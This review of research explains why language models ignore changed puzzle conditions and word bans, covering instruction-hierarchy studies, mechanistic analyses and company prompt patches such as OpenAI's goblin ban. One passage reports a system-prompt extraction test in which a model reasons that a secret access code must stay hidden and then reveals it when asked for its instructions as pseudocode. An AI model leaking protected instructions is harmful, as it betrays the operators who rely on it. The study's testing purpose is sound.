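They describe three ways this happens. In the first, the model reinterprets the condition. One puzzle changes Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem by making the pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. The model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, read the phrase as "temporarily infertile", and applied the usual Fibonacci growth.

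In the second, the model treats the condition as the user's mistake. One prompt included the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to the classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model dismissed this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

In the third, models "focus selectively on a portion of provided instructions", typically the last or most noticeable part. A reply to the coin puzzle would fit this description if it planned weighings to find the rumoured heavier coin and ignored the statement that all the coins are identical.

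### What hints and shorter reasoning changed

Jang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent these errors by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and to follow the instructions as written. They tested three wordings, one for each kind of failure. In a separate test, they cut off the reasoning after a set number of tokens and made the model answer. The figures are percentages of correct replies.

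| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| First hint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Second hint | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Third hint | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| Reasoning cut off after 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

The researchers conclude that the model stays rigid despite the hints, and most of its answers to the altered problems were still wrong. Their results are somewhat more encouraging, since the first hint raised scores on these problems by 13 points on AIME and 10 on MATH500 without lowering scores on the originals. The size of these gains is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Without reasoning or hints, the same model scored 43% and 47%, so even the best hint recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy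 the model lost when it used reasoning.

Cutting the reasoning short helped more on the altered AIME problems but made results on the original ones much worse, so it isn't reliable for a user who doesn't know which kind of problem is coming.

### Science problems from 2026

More recent evidence suggests that reasoning now helps, at least in science. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one condition in each of a set of standard calculation problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Turning reasoning on reduced the performance gap between the altered and ordinary problems for every model tested, but didn't close it.

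This study's design is stronger than ReasoningTrap's in one respect. Before running the models, the researchers calculated the exact numbers the old method would give, and several models returned those numbers. A wrong answer could come from an arithmetic slip, but a whole set of matching numbers is hard to explain unless the models used the old method.

Models had the most trouble when the changed condition made a formula invalid, as turbulence does to an equation for smooth flow. They solved 42% of these problems overall. On the clearest example, seven of the nine model configurations gave the predicted wrong answer.

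### Where an instruction gets lost

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the process failed. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied this using cases where the user's instructions contradict the company's system prompt and the model should follow the system prompt. They read the model's written reasoning and sorted each failure by the first step that went wrong. The model may miss or misstate an instruction. It may mention both instructions but give priority to the wrong one. Or its reasoning may reach the right decision, but its reply doesn't follow it.

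They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 conflicts over safety. They placed 0, 4 or 8 unrelated exchanges between the two instructions. No single kind of failure was the most frequent throughout:

- On the formatting rules, Qwen3.6 mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were close together. As the distance grew, most of its failures came from missing the earlier one.
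- Gemma 4 showed the same shift towards missed instructions but failed less often overall.
- On safety, Qwen3.6 mainly gave priority to the wrong instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply.

In one example of the last kind, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, a rough outline of a program. The model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the code, but then included the code in the reply.

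Another test shows that a model can notice a conflict without acting on it. Gemma 4 had a system prompt instructing it to reply only in English, and the user then asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one unrelated exchange separated the instruction from the request, and in no cases when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it separately whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it almost always answered correctly.

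Having the model check its draft and correct any violation may work better than a general warning. This reduced failures on the formatting rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Reminding models to follow the higher-priority instruction also greatly reduced these failures, but it could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse on safety. A similar check of the draft might catch "the horse is called Friday", but it would be harder because the prompt doesn't include the famous riddle for comparison.

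Jang and colleagues (2025) describe failures that resemble the first two kinds. Ignoring part of a puzzle is like missing an instruction. Dismissing a condition as a typo is closer to choosing the wrong instruction, since the model has read the condition and set it aside. In both studies, however, the written reasoning may not fully show how the model reached its answer.

### Keeping a first answer after new facts

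In the puzzles so far, the changed condition was in the prompt from the start, but *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) introduces it after the model has answered. For example, a conversation might state that atools normally hum and that Deraw is an atool, then ask whether Deraw hums. After the model says yes, a new fact makes Deraw an exception. A program works out the correct answer at every turn, and the model can't have memorised it because the words are invented.

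The researchers ran 900 such conversations with nine models. Some conversations used general rules with exceptions, as in the example. Others used nested categories, where a subcategory inherits a property unless something blocks it. The table shows how often a model kept its first answer after the new facts had overturned it.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 48% | 22% |
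| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 3% | under 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B did worse with reasoning on ReasoningTrap, but here reasoning almost eliminated the problem. A possible explanation is that these conversations have no famous solution for the reasoning to drift towards, and working step by step helps the model keep track of several facts. This fits both results, but neither study tested it.

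The models also had trouble with individual turns. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time when a new fact overturned its current "yes" under the rules. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but correctly changed its answer only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as the model failing to act on something it has recognised, as with the secret code in the pseudocode.

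The two questions may be less inconsistent than they look, because in ordinary English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. The order of the questions also mattered. When the question about the new fact's effect came first, Gemma 4 31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80% to 41%. A model that understood the effect should be able to name it in either order.

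### Memory, format or a suspected typo

A model that answers the famous version of a question may be repeating a memorised solution, reacting to a format that usually signals a trick, or sensibly guessing that the user mistyped a well-known puzzle.

The recall test directly supports memory as an explanation, and so do the science problems, where models gave the exact results of the familiar method. But the riddle study can't fully separate memory from format, because its markers recorded whether a reply used a trick, not whether it was the trick from the original riddle. A model that got the egg question wrong could have repeated the original trick about the basket, which would suggest memory, or invented a new one, which would suggest that the format was enough. Llama 3.3 70B recalled only a tenth of the riddles nearly verbatim and still did 23 points worse on the altered ones, which fits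 either explanation. Testing a model on new riddles written after its training ended, in versions with and without a trick, would help separate the two.

The riddle format can't be the whole explanation, since the science problems don't look like riddles. Memory of particular texts can't be either, since models also kept their first answers about invented words. But those first answers were in the context, which may itself have influenced the models.

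It is reasonable to think that the model treats the changed condition as a typo. Hardly anyone would seriously ask how a cowboy who arrives on Friday and stays three days can leave on Monday, and a person who got that message from a friend might well assume the friend had garbled the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is rational if riddles in the training data nearly always have one. They reply, fairly, that the models still aren't checking whether the question needs a trick. But the typo explanation matters to users, because a model that detects a possible typo could answer the question as written and mention the famous version too. The researchers discouraged this by asking for one definitive answer.

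The typo explanation is much weaker as a general defence. No one would write "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, and when Jang and colleagues (2025) explicitly ruled out typos, Qwen3-32B still got most of the altered problems wrong. A model also has to detect a change before it can treat it as a typo. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, reasoning didn't lead the models to check whether the usual method still applied.

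## What a ban on a word does inside the model

A ban on a word, like a changed condition in a riddle, is only more text in the context, so a model can fail to act on it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) traces how the forbidden word's logit builds up inside a small open model, both when a ban works and when it fails.

### The pull towards the word before the ban

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion weights in 28 layers, on 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) and "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). The set also includes common-sense questions and surreal invented sentences. To check that the answers were obvious, Rana had another model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts on which its answer matched.

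Each prompt had two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and one also banned the obvious answer, for example with "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

Rana calls the pull towards the word semantic pressure. It is the probability P₀ that the model gives the word when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

Here v ranges over the written forms of the word, with different capitals and with or without a leading space. P(v) is the probability of that form, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word stops there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". P₁ is the same quantity as P₀ but with the ban in the prompt, so P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowers the word's probability.

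The model gave 16 replies to each prompt with a ban, at temperature 1.

| P₀ | Prompts | Replies containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A curve fitted to all 40,000 replies puts the chance of a violation at

1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

which rises from 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts vary widely around this curve, so P₀ predicts the failure rate of a large group of prompts much better than it predicts the result for any one of them.

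Even in the highest band, the ban considerably reduced how often the model gave the word, which it would otherwise have given at least 80% of the time. These bans are also unusually hard to obey, because most of the prompts have only one good answer. A model that can't say "Paris" and must answer in one word has to give a wrong capital or an evasive reply. A request for a tree other than an oak doesn't create this conflict.

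### Attention and the feed-forward part

At each position in a text, the model holds a vector, and every layer adds to it twice. The attention part adds information from elsewhere in the prompt, such as the words "do not" or the forbidden word itself. The feed-forward part uses only the vector at its own position and tends to add associations learned in training, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The vector after the last layer determines the logits.

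Because the finished vector is a sum of these additions, the forbidden word's logit is a sum too. Rana calculated the share of each part of each layer with a method called direct logit attribution:

contribution = [(g × output) ÷ r] · u

The output is the vector the part added, and u is the stored vector for the first token of the forbidden word. The model rescales the finished vector before comparing it with the stored vectors, and g and r represent that rescaling. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The parts' contributions and the starting vector's contribution add up to the word's logit.

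The layers are numbered from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word has almost no probability, with or without the ban. Successes and failures diverge in the last six layers. The table gives the last layer's average contributions under the ban for prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8.

| Part of layer 27 | Ban worked | Ban failed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |

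Whether the ban works or fails, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit and the feed-forward part raises it. When the ban fails, attention lowers it less and the feed-forward part raises it more. Together these differences come to about 3 nats, which would make the forbidden word more than 20 times as likely relative to a rival whose logit stayed the same. Without the ban, the contributions are nearly the same in both cases, so a stronger association with the word doesn't explain why some bans fail.

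However, Rana attributes only the forbidden word's logit. The feed-forward part may also raise the logits of rival words, so the +12.4 figure doesn't show how far it moved the forbidden word ahead of them.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of the cases where a ban failed and 93% of the cases where it worked, so this pattern doesn't by itself explain the failures. The first version of Rana's study didn't make this comparison and had errors in several measurements. Rana reran every experiment for the current version.

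### Two kinds of failure and a third group

To sort the failures, Rana took one reply to each prompt at temperature zero and counted the ban as failed if the reply contained the banned word. The ban failed on 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it ("priming") | 27.2% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough ("override") | 39.9% |
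| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 32.9% |

The probabilities in the next table are invented to show how the first two kinds work.

| Invented example | Answer | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming: "The old house was ___", with "haunted" banned | haunted | 10% | 45% |
| | empty | 50% | 30% |
| | all other words | 40% | 25% |
| Override: "The capital of France is ___", with "Paris" banned | Paris | 97% | 60% |
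| | Lyon | 1% | 15% |
| | all other words | 2% | 25% |

In the first example, the model would have said "empty" if the user hadn't mentioned "haunted". In the second, the ban lowers the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" from 97:1 to 4:1. That is a drop of 3.2 nats, but "Paris" started 4.6 nats ahead, so it stays ahead. According to Rana, the late feed-forward layers supply most of that lead. The sorting uses only the probabilities, though, and the evidence for the feed-forward layers' role comes from the group averages.

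The priming group includes any rise in the word's probability, even one from 97% to 98% that made no difference to the answer. Only 62 failures of any kind started from a P₀ below 0.2, so at least 108 of the 170 priming failures involved a word that was already fairly likely. The ban also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of successes. Overall, the probability rose on about one prompt in six, and 7% of all prompts had both a rise and a failure.

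Among the prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the ban made almost no difference on average, because a drop of 0.02 in the word's probability on the 942 prompts where it worked nearly cancelled out a rise of 0.41 on the 62 where it failed. Where P₀ was 0.8 or higher, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 when it worked and by 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, because the ban fails only when the word stays likely enough to be chosen.

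### Replacing the model's internal values

To test causes, Rana used activation patching on 250 of the prompts. The program runs the prompt with the ban but, at one layer, replaces the vector at the position where the answer begins with the vector from the run without the ban. If the banned word then becomes more likely, the original vector was lowering its probability.

Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Where the ban had worked, swaps in layers 20 to 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, and swaps in the last two layers raised it by 0.24 and 0.38. Where the ban had failed, swaps from layer 20 onwards lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had on average been making the word more likely.

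The experiment supports the claim that the ban takes effect late, but less strongly than it appears to. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer must reproduce the answer the model gives without the ban, whatever the mechanism, so the figure of 0.38 adds no evidence about causes. Rana also chose similar numbers of failures from each band of P₀, but 70% of all failures come from the highest band, where the ban usually lowers the probability. The group average therefore makes priming look more typical than it is.

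Rana also swapped the attention output of single layers, which changed the probability by at most 0.10. Rana didn't swap the feed-forward output separately, so the evidence that the feed-forward part causes failures is still only correlational.

### The white bear comparison

In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people not to think of a white bear. Trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more easily, possibly because people have to keep the thought active to check that they are avoiding it. Being busy with something else can strengthen this effect.

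A ban on a word could affect a language model in two ways that resemble its effect on people. It might make the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it, which is expected because the model has to read the ban. It might also make the concept more active than an ordinary mention would, which is closer to the human effect.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked at distraction. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that name a topic, forbid a word and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured the forbidden word's probability after that text in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their measure of rebound is

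log₂ p(word after this text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

so a rebound of 3 bits means that the word is eight times as likely as it typically is after the longest texts. Most models showed a rebound. It tended to be strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

The comparison text contains the ban too, so the measure can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of the word having just appeared. Mann and colleagues also prepared prompts without the ban, but didn't use them in their rebound figures. In eight of the nine models, the rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractor texts, although they write that longer distractors intensify it. This decline looks more like an ordinary recency effect, in which a word becomes less likely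 the longer ago it appeared, than like a person's suppression breaking down under strain.

Mann and colleagues tested causes in one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by disabling its attention heads one at a time. Each layer has many of these heads, which work in parallel. About 27% of the heads contributed to the rebound and 30% worked against it, while 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total. The heads that amplified the rebound most were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, earlier than the layers where Rana's successes and failures diverge. The two results don't contradict each other, because Mann and colleagues disabled only attention heads and used a different model and task.

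In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared banning a concept with asking for it. They asked models to describe a scene, such as an arctic environment, and either said nothing about a white bear, asked the model to include one, or told it not to mention one. They then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in the model's internal vectors. The table shows average probe scores in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

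| Layer | Never mentioned | Banned | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A banned concept is usually only slightly harder to detect than a mentioned one. The exceptions are in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, layer 3 scored 0.67 for a ban and 0.37 for a mention. Word order may explain this, because the sample ban ends with the concept ("Do not mention white bear") while the sample mention continues after it.

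The effect on what the models wrote is less clear. When a prompt banned a concept, replies were slightly closer in meaning to that concept than when the prompt never mentioned it (average similarity of 0.285 versus 0.273). However, banning something unrelated, such as flowers, produced a similarity of 0.297, so the small increase isn't evidence that banning a particular concept brings replies closer to it.

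Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that no reply under a ban contained the forbidden term. But their method removes replies that break the ban, and they count only 375 replies in this condition instead of 408. If all 33 missing replies broke the ban, about 8% of replies would have contained the term, close to the 10% for prompts that never mentioned the concept.

Together, the three studies support the claim that a ban leaves the forbidden concept active inside the model and can occasionally make the word more likely. They don't show that banning a word generally makes it more active than mentioning it does, or that a ban usually makes the word more likely. Rana's results suggest that a ban makes a word less likely when it is one the model was most likely to give without the ban.

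Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same order in Claude. For each word, the researchers found an internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say it later. When they told Claude not to think about something, the pattern for it was weaker than when they told Claude to think about it, but much stronger than when they never mentioned it. The instruction was about thinking, so this doesn't show how often Claude breaks a ban on writing a word.

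### How to word a ban

Since naming a word can make it more likely, Rana suggests banning the category ("Do not mention any cities"), giving a positive instruction ("Use only general geographic terms") or describing the word without naming it. Mann and colleagues suggest telling the model to focus on something else. Neither study tested its suggestions. Other experiments have tried similar wordings, but none tested the category ban.

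Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried bans that described the concept instead of naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". In all three models they tested, the concept was easier to detect than when the prompt left it out, but harder than when the prompt named it. The replies were about as close in meaning to the concept as when the ban named it. Describing the concept therefore doesn't keep it out of the model, because the model has to identify what the description refers to.

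Naming the forbidden words in the prompt can also work well. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules 34% of the time without a ban and 91% of the time when the prompt listed the forbidden words. When the researchers instead weakened the model's internal patterns for those words without naming them in the prompt, the figure was 56%. Weakening these patterns is different from rewording a prompt, but the result shows that leaving the words out isn't an advantage in itself.

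For Gemma, the most reliable method in that study was to block the forbidden tokens while the model wrote, which raised compliance to 98.5%. Users of commercial models often can't do this, but they can have a program search each reply for the word and request a new reply if it appears.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared positive and prohibitive wording in a project's standing instructions to a coding agent, a model that edits software. The rule required a marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. The figures show how often the agent marked all of those functions.

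| Model | "Add the comment" | The same, with a reason | "Never" change a function without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The positive version did better in every model, although the difference was too small to be reliable for Opus 5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next. But the prohibition in this comparison is a roundabout way of asking for something, and a user who wants a word left out has no such simple positive version. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence per style, so the results may depend on those particular sentences.

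Another experiment shows how much an instruction's wording can matter. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for replies of an exact length, wording the request in several ways. Across 11 models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5% of the time, "Do not use more or fewer than N words" 39.0%, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 28.9%. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" is also negative, but it produced the right length 50.1% of the time.

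In a further test on nine models, the original positive sentence scored 54.9% and the "avoid" version scored 33.8%. A positive sentence with the number at the end scored only 36.7%. So negation isn't the only reason a wording fails, and a short, direct sentence may matter as much as a positive one.

A user can also give a replacement for each banned word. Devadiga and Chopra (2026), in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, wanted models to reply in Tulu, an Indian language with little text online. The models kept using words from Kannada, a related and better-documented language, so the prompt listed 50 Kannada words to avoid, each with the Tulu word to use instead. Removing this list from the full prompt raised the share of replies with a forbidden word from 5% to 18% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 7% to 23% in GPT-4o and from 6% to 21% in Llama 3.1 70B.

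The pairs clearly helped, but Devadiga and Chopra didn't test the ban without the alternatives. The models may not have known the Tulu words. A model already knows plenty of alternatives to a word like "oak", so naming one could just make it the new default.

Developers can train models to follow such instructions better. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes training a model to avoid a topic named in the prompt and discuss a stated alternative, such as British universities instead of American ones. This doesn't show which wording works best in a model without that training.

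### From small open models to frontier models

Rana, Mann and colleagues, and Ramnauth and Scassellati all used open models because their methods need access to a model's internal values. Most had between 350 million and 20 billion weights. Some, such as GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, are base models, so their failures are weak evidence about assistants.

The internal pattern seems to carry over to larger models, since Anthropic found the same order of banned, mentioned and absent concepts in Claude. Failure rates don't carry over as easily. Rana's curve predicts violations in about 31% of replies for an answer as dominant as GPT-4o's 42, but GPT-4o never broke the ban on 42. Model size may not be the main reason, because GPT-4o had 99 other valid numbers to choose from, while Rana's model often had no other good answer.

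Reasoning before the reply can also help a model obey a ban. In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 97% of descriptions with reasoning and 72% without it. Rana's model answered immediately, whereas many current assistants reason first and can notice a forbidden word before they write the reply.

The wording still affects newer and larger models. Zhan and colleagues tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When they replaced the positive instruction with "Use no word count except N", Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth.

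It is unknown whether late feed-forward layers also determine the outcome in frontier models, and outsiders can't check without the weights. But they could repeat the first half of Rana's study on some commercial models, because comparing P₀ with P₁ requires only token probabilities, like those Jang and colleagues obtained for GPT-4o.

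## Bans on goblins and fonts in company prompts

Companies also write bans into the prompts of their own products. OpenAI did this when a model kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic did it when Claude kept giving web pages the same font. Most of the evidence in both cases comes from the companies themselves.

### How a playful personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. The rise didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

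Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor, and the parts OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other reply.

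The team then examined RL by comparing replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature replies higher. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Typicality bias can't explain this preference, since a goblin isn't a typical metaphor. The case is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' account, in which a difference in reward can outweigh an answer's low starting probability.

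OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, though from a much lower level. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy replies to ordinary ones. That is plausible, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI doesn't describe a run without the reward.

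It explains the spread as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word appears more often in the replies the model produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for SFT.
5. The model trained on these examples becomes even more likely to use the word.

The last two steps matter most for the spread. SFT trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in its examples, so if the reused replies no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

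In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the case on a small scale. They fine-tuned two open models on replies that always contained the word "goblin", with the same system prompt in every example, and tested the models under other prompts. The table shows how often the word appeared when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
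|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with a penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty is a KL divergence, as in preference training, but it applies only to replies without a system prompt. It keeps those replies close to the original model's. A developer could use a similar penalty to keep a habit from spreading beyond one personality.

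Under a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit hardly spread to other prompts even without the penalty. The model's rate of using the word was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than its average under the others. In general, habits spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its usual one. On this evidence, a habit of mentioning goblins that was rewarded in only one personality should mostly have stayed in that personality.

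But the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8 when Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, and then again under one of three other prompts. The reused examples in OpenAI's loop may have had a similar effect, but the parallel is loose. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's loop began with a reward.

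### The line in the Codex prompt

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These last two changes address the problem in training by changing what later models learn.

They came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed immediately, and OpenAI added a ban to the agent's standing instructions.

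Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the line, which appears twice in the prompt and forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creatures unless the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. A Google employee had posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" several times in one day in messages to its user. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was one of the reasons for the line.

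The line is a patch that changes the context in one product and leaves the weights as they were, so it doesn't affect GPT-5.5 anywhere else. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines mentioning goblins in its instructions, for users who want goblins back. But a patch can be applied to a finished model, and this one still lets Codex discuss goblins with a programmer whose game includes them, which blocking the word's tokens would prevent.

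OpenAI gives no figures for how well the line works, and the outside evidence is anecdotal. The published command would make it easy to run the same coding tasks with and without the line and count mentions of creatures. Such a test could also compare banning the whole category with banning a list of names, since naming a word can sometimes make a model more likely to use it. OpenAI also gives no figures for a model trained after the repair, so its evidence for the cause is stronger than its evidence that the line or the repair works.

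### Em dashes

OpenAI had already dealt with complaints about another habit, ChatGPT's use of the em dash. Many readers take this long dash between clauses as a sign of machine-written text. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT now obeyed users who told it in their custom instructions not to use em dashes. Custom instructions are preferences saved in the user's settings. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT had previously ignored the request. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that the company confirmed the change on Threads, and Digital Trends warns that a request typed into the chat might not work as well. Altman gave no failure rate in his post.

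Freeburg (2026) tested a similar ban four months later in *The Last Fingerprint*. Four models wrote essays with no restrictions, then with an instruction to avoid markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text), and then with both that instruction and a ban on em dashes. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restrictions | No markdown | No markdown or em dashes |
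|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

Under the ban, GPT-4.1 used about two-thirds fewer dashes, but still more than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. When asked for 5,000-word essays, it cut its dashes by only about half, from 14.03 to 6.97. The two newer models used none under the ban. The instruction about markdown had already removed nearly all of Claude's dashes, although it never mentions them.

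This isn't a direct test of Altman's claim, because Freeburg sent the prompts through the companies' programming interfaces, so ChatGPT's custom instructions played no part. GPT-5.4 also rarely used em dashes, so there were few to suppress. In a separate run without restrictions, it used 1.43 per 1,000 words, compared with 10.62 for GPT-4.1. Freeburg attributes the drop to OpenAI's tuning, which would mean the company fixed the problem in training. That is likely, though the essays can't show what OpenAI changed.

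Post-training can remove the em dash habit. The Llama 3.1 8B base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version wrote none. Freeburg's counts cover only dashes and markdown, so they don't show whether the models that obeyed the ban began to overuse something else, such as semicolons.

### From Inter to Space Grotesk

The best-documented replacement in a company's prompt concerns fonts. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills*, a November 2025 post, reports that when a user asks for a web page without guidance on its look, models almost always choose the font Inter, purple gradients on a white background and very little animation. Anthropic attributes this to the dominance of safe designs among the web pages in the training data. Frequency may explain why Inter is a candidate at all, but it may not be the whole reason models choose it, since the most frequent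 word in Parikh's census was usually not the winner.

Anthropic reports that telling Claude to avoid Inter and Roboto improves the results immediately. One prompt in the post bans Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and system fonts, and suggests better ones, including Space Grotesk for pages that should look like code. In a longer prompt later in the post, Anthropic warns Claude that it still tends to converge on common choices across generations, and gives Space Grotesk as the example.

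This looks like the unusual-fruit test, where "durian" replaced "apple". Space Grotesk may have been Claude's next most likely font once Inter was banned, but Claude may instead have picked it up from the list of suggestions. Anthropic doesn't say which prompt it was using when it noticed the pattern. Running the ban without the suggestions would distinguish between these explanations.

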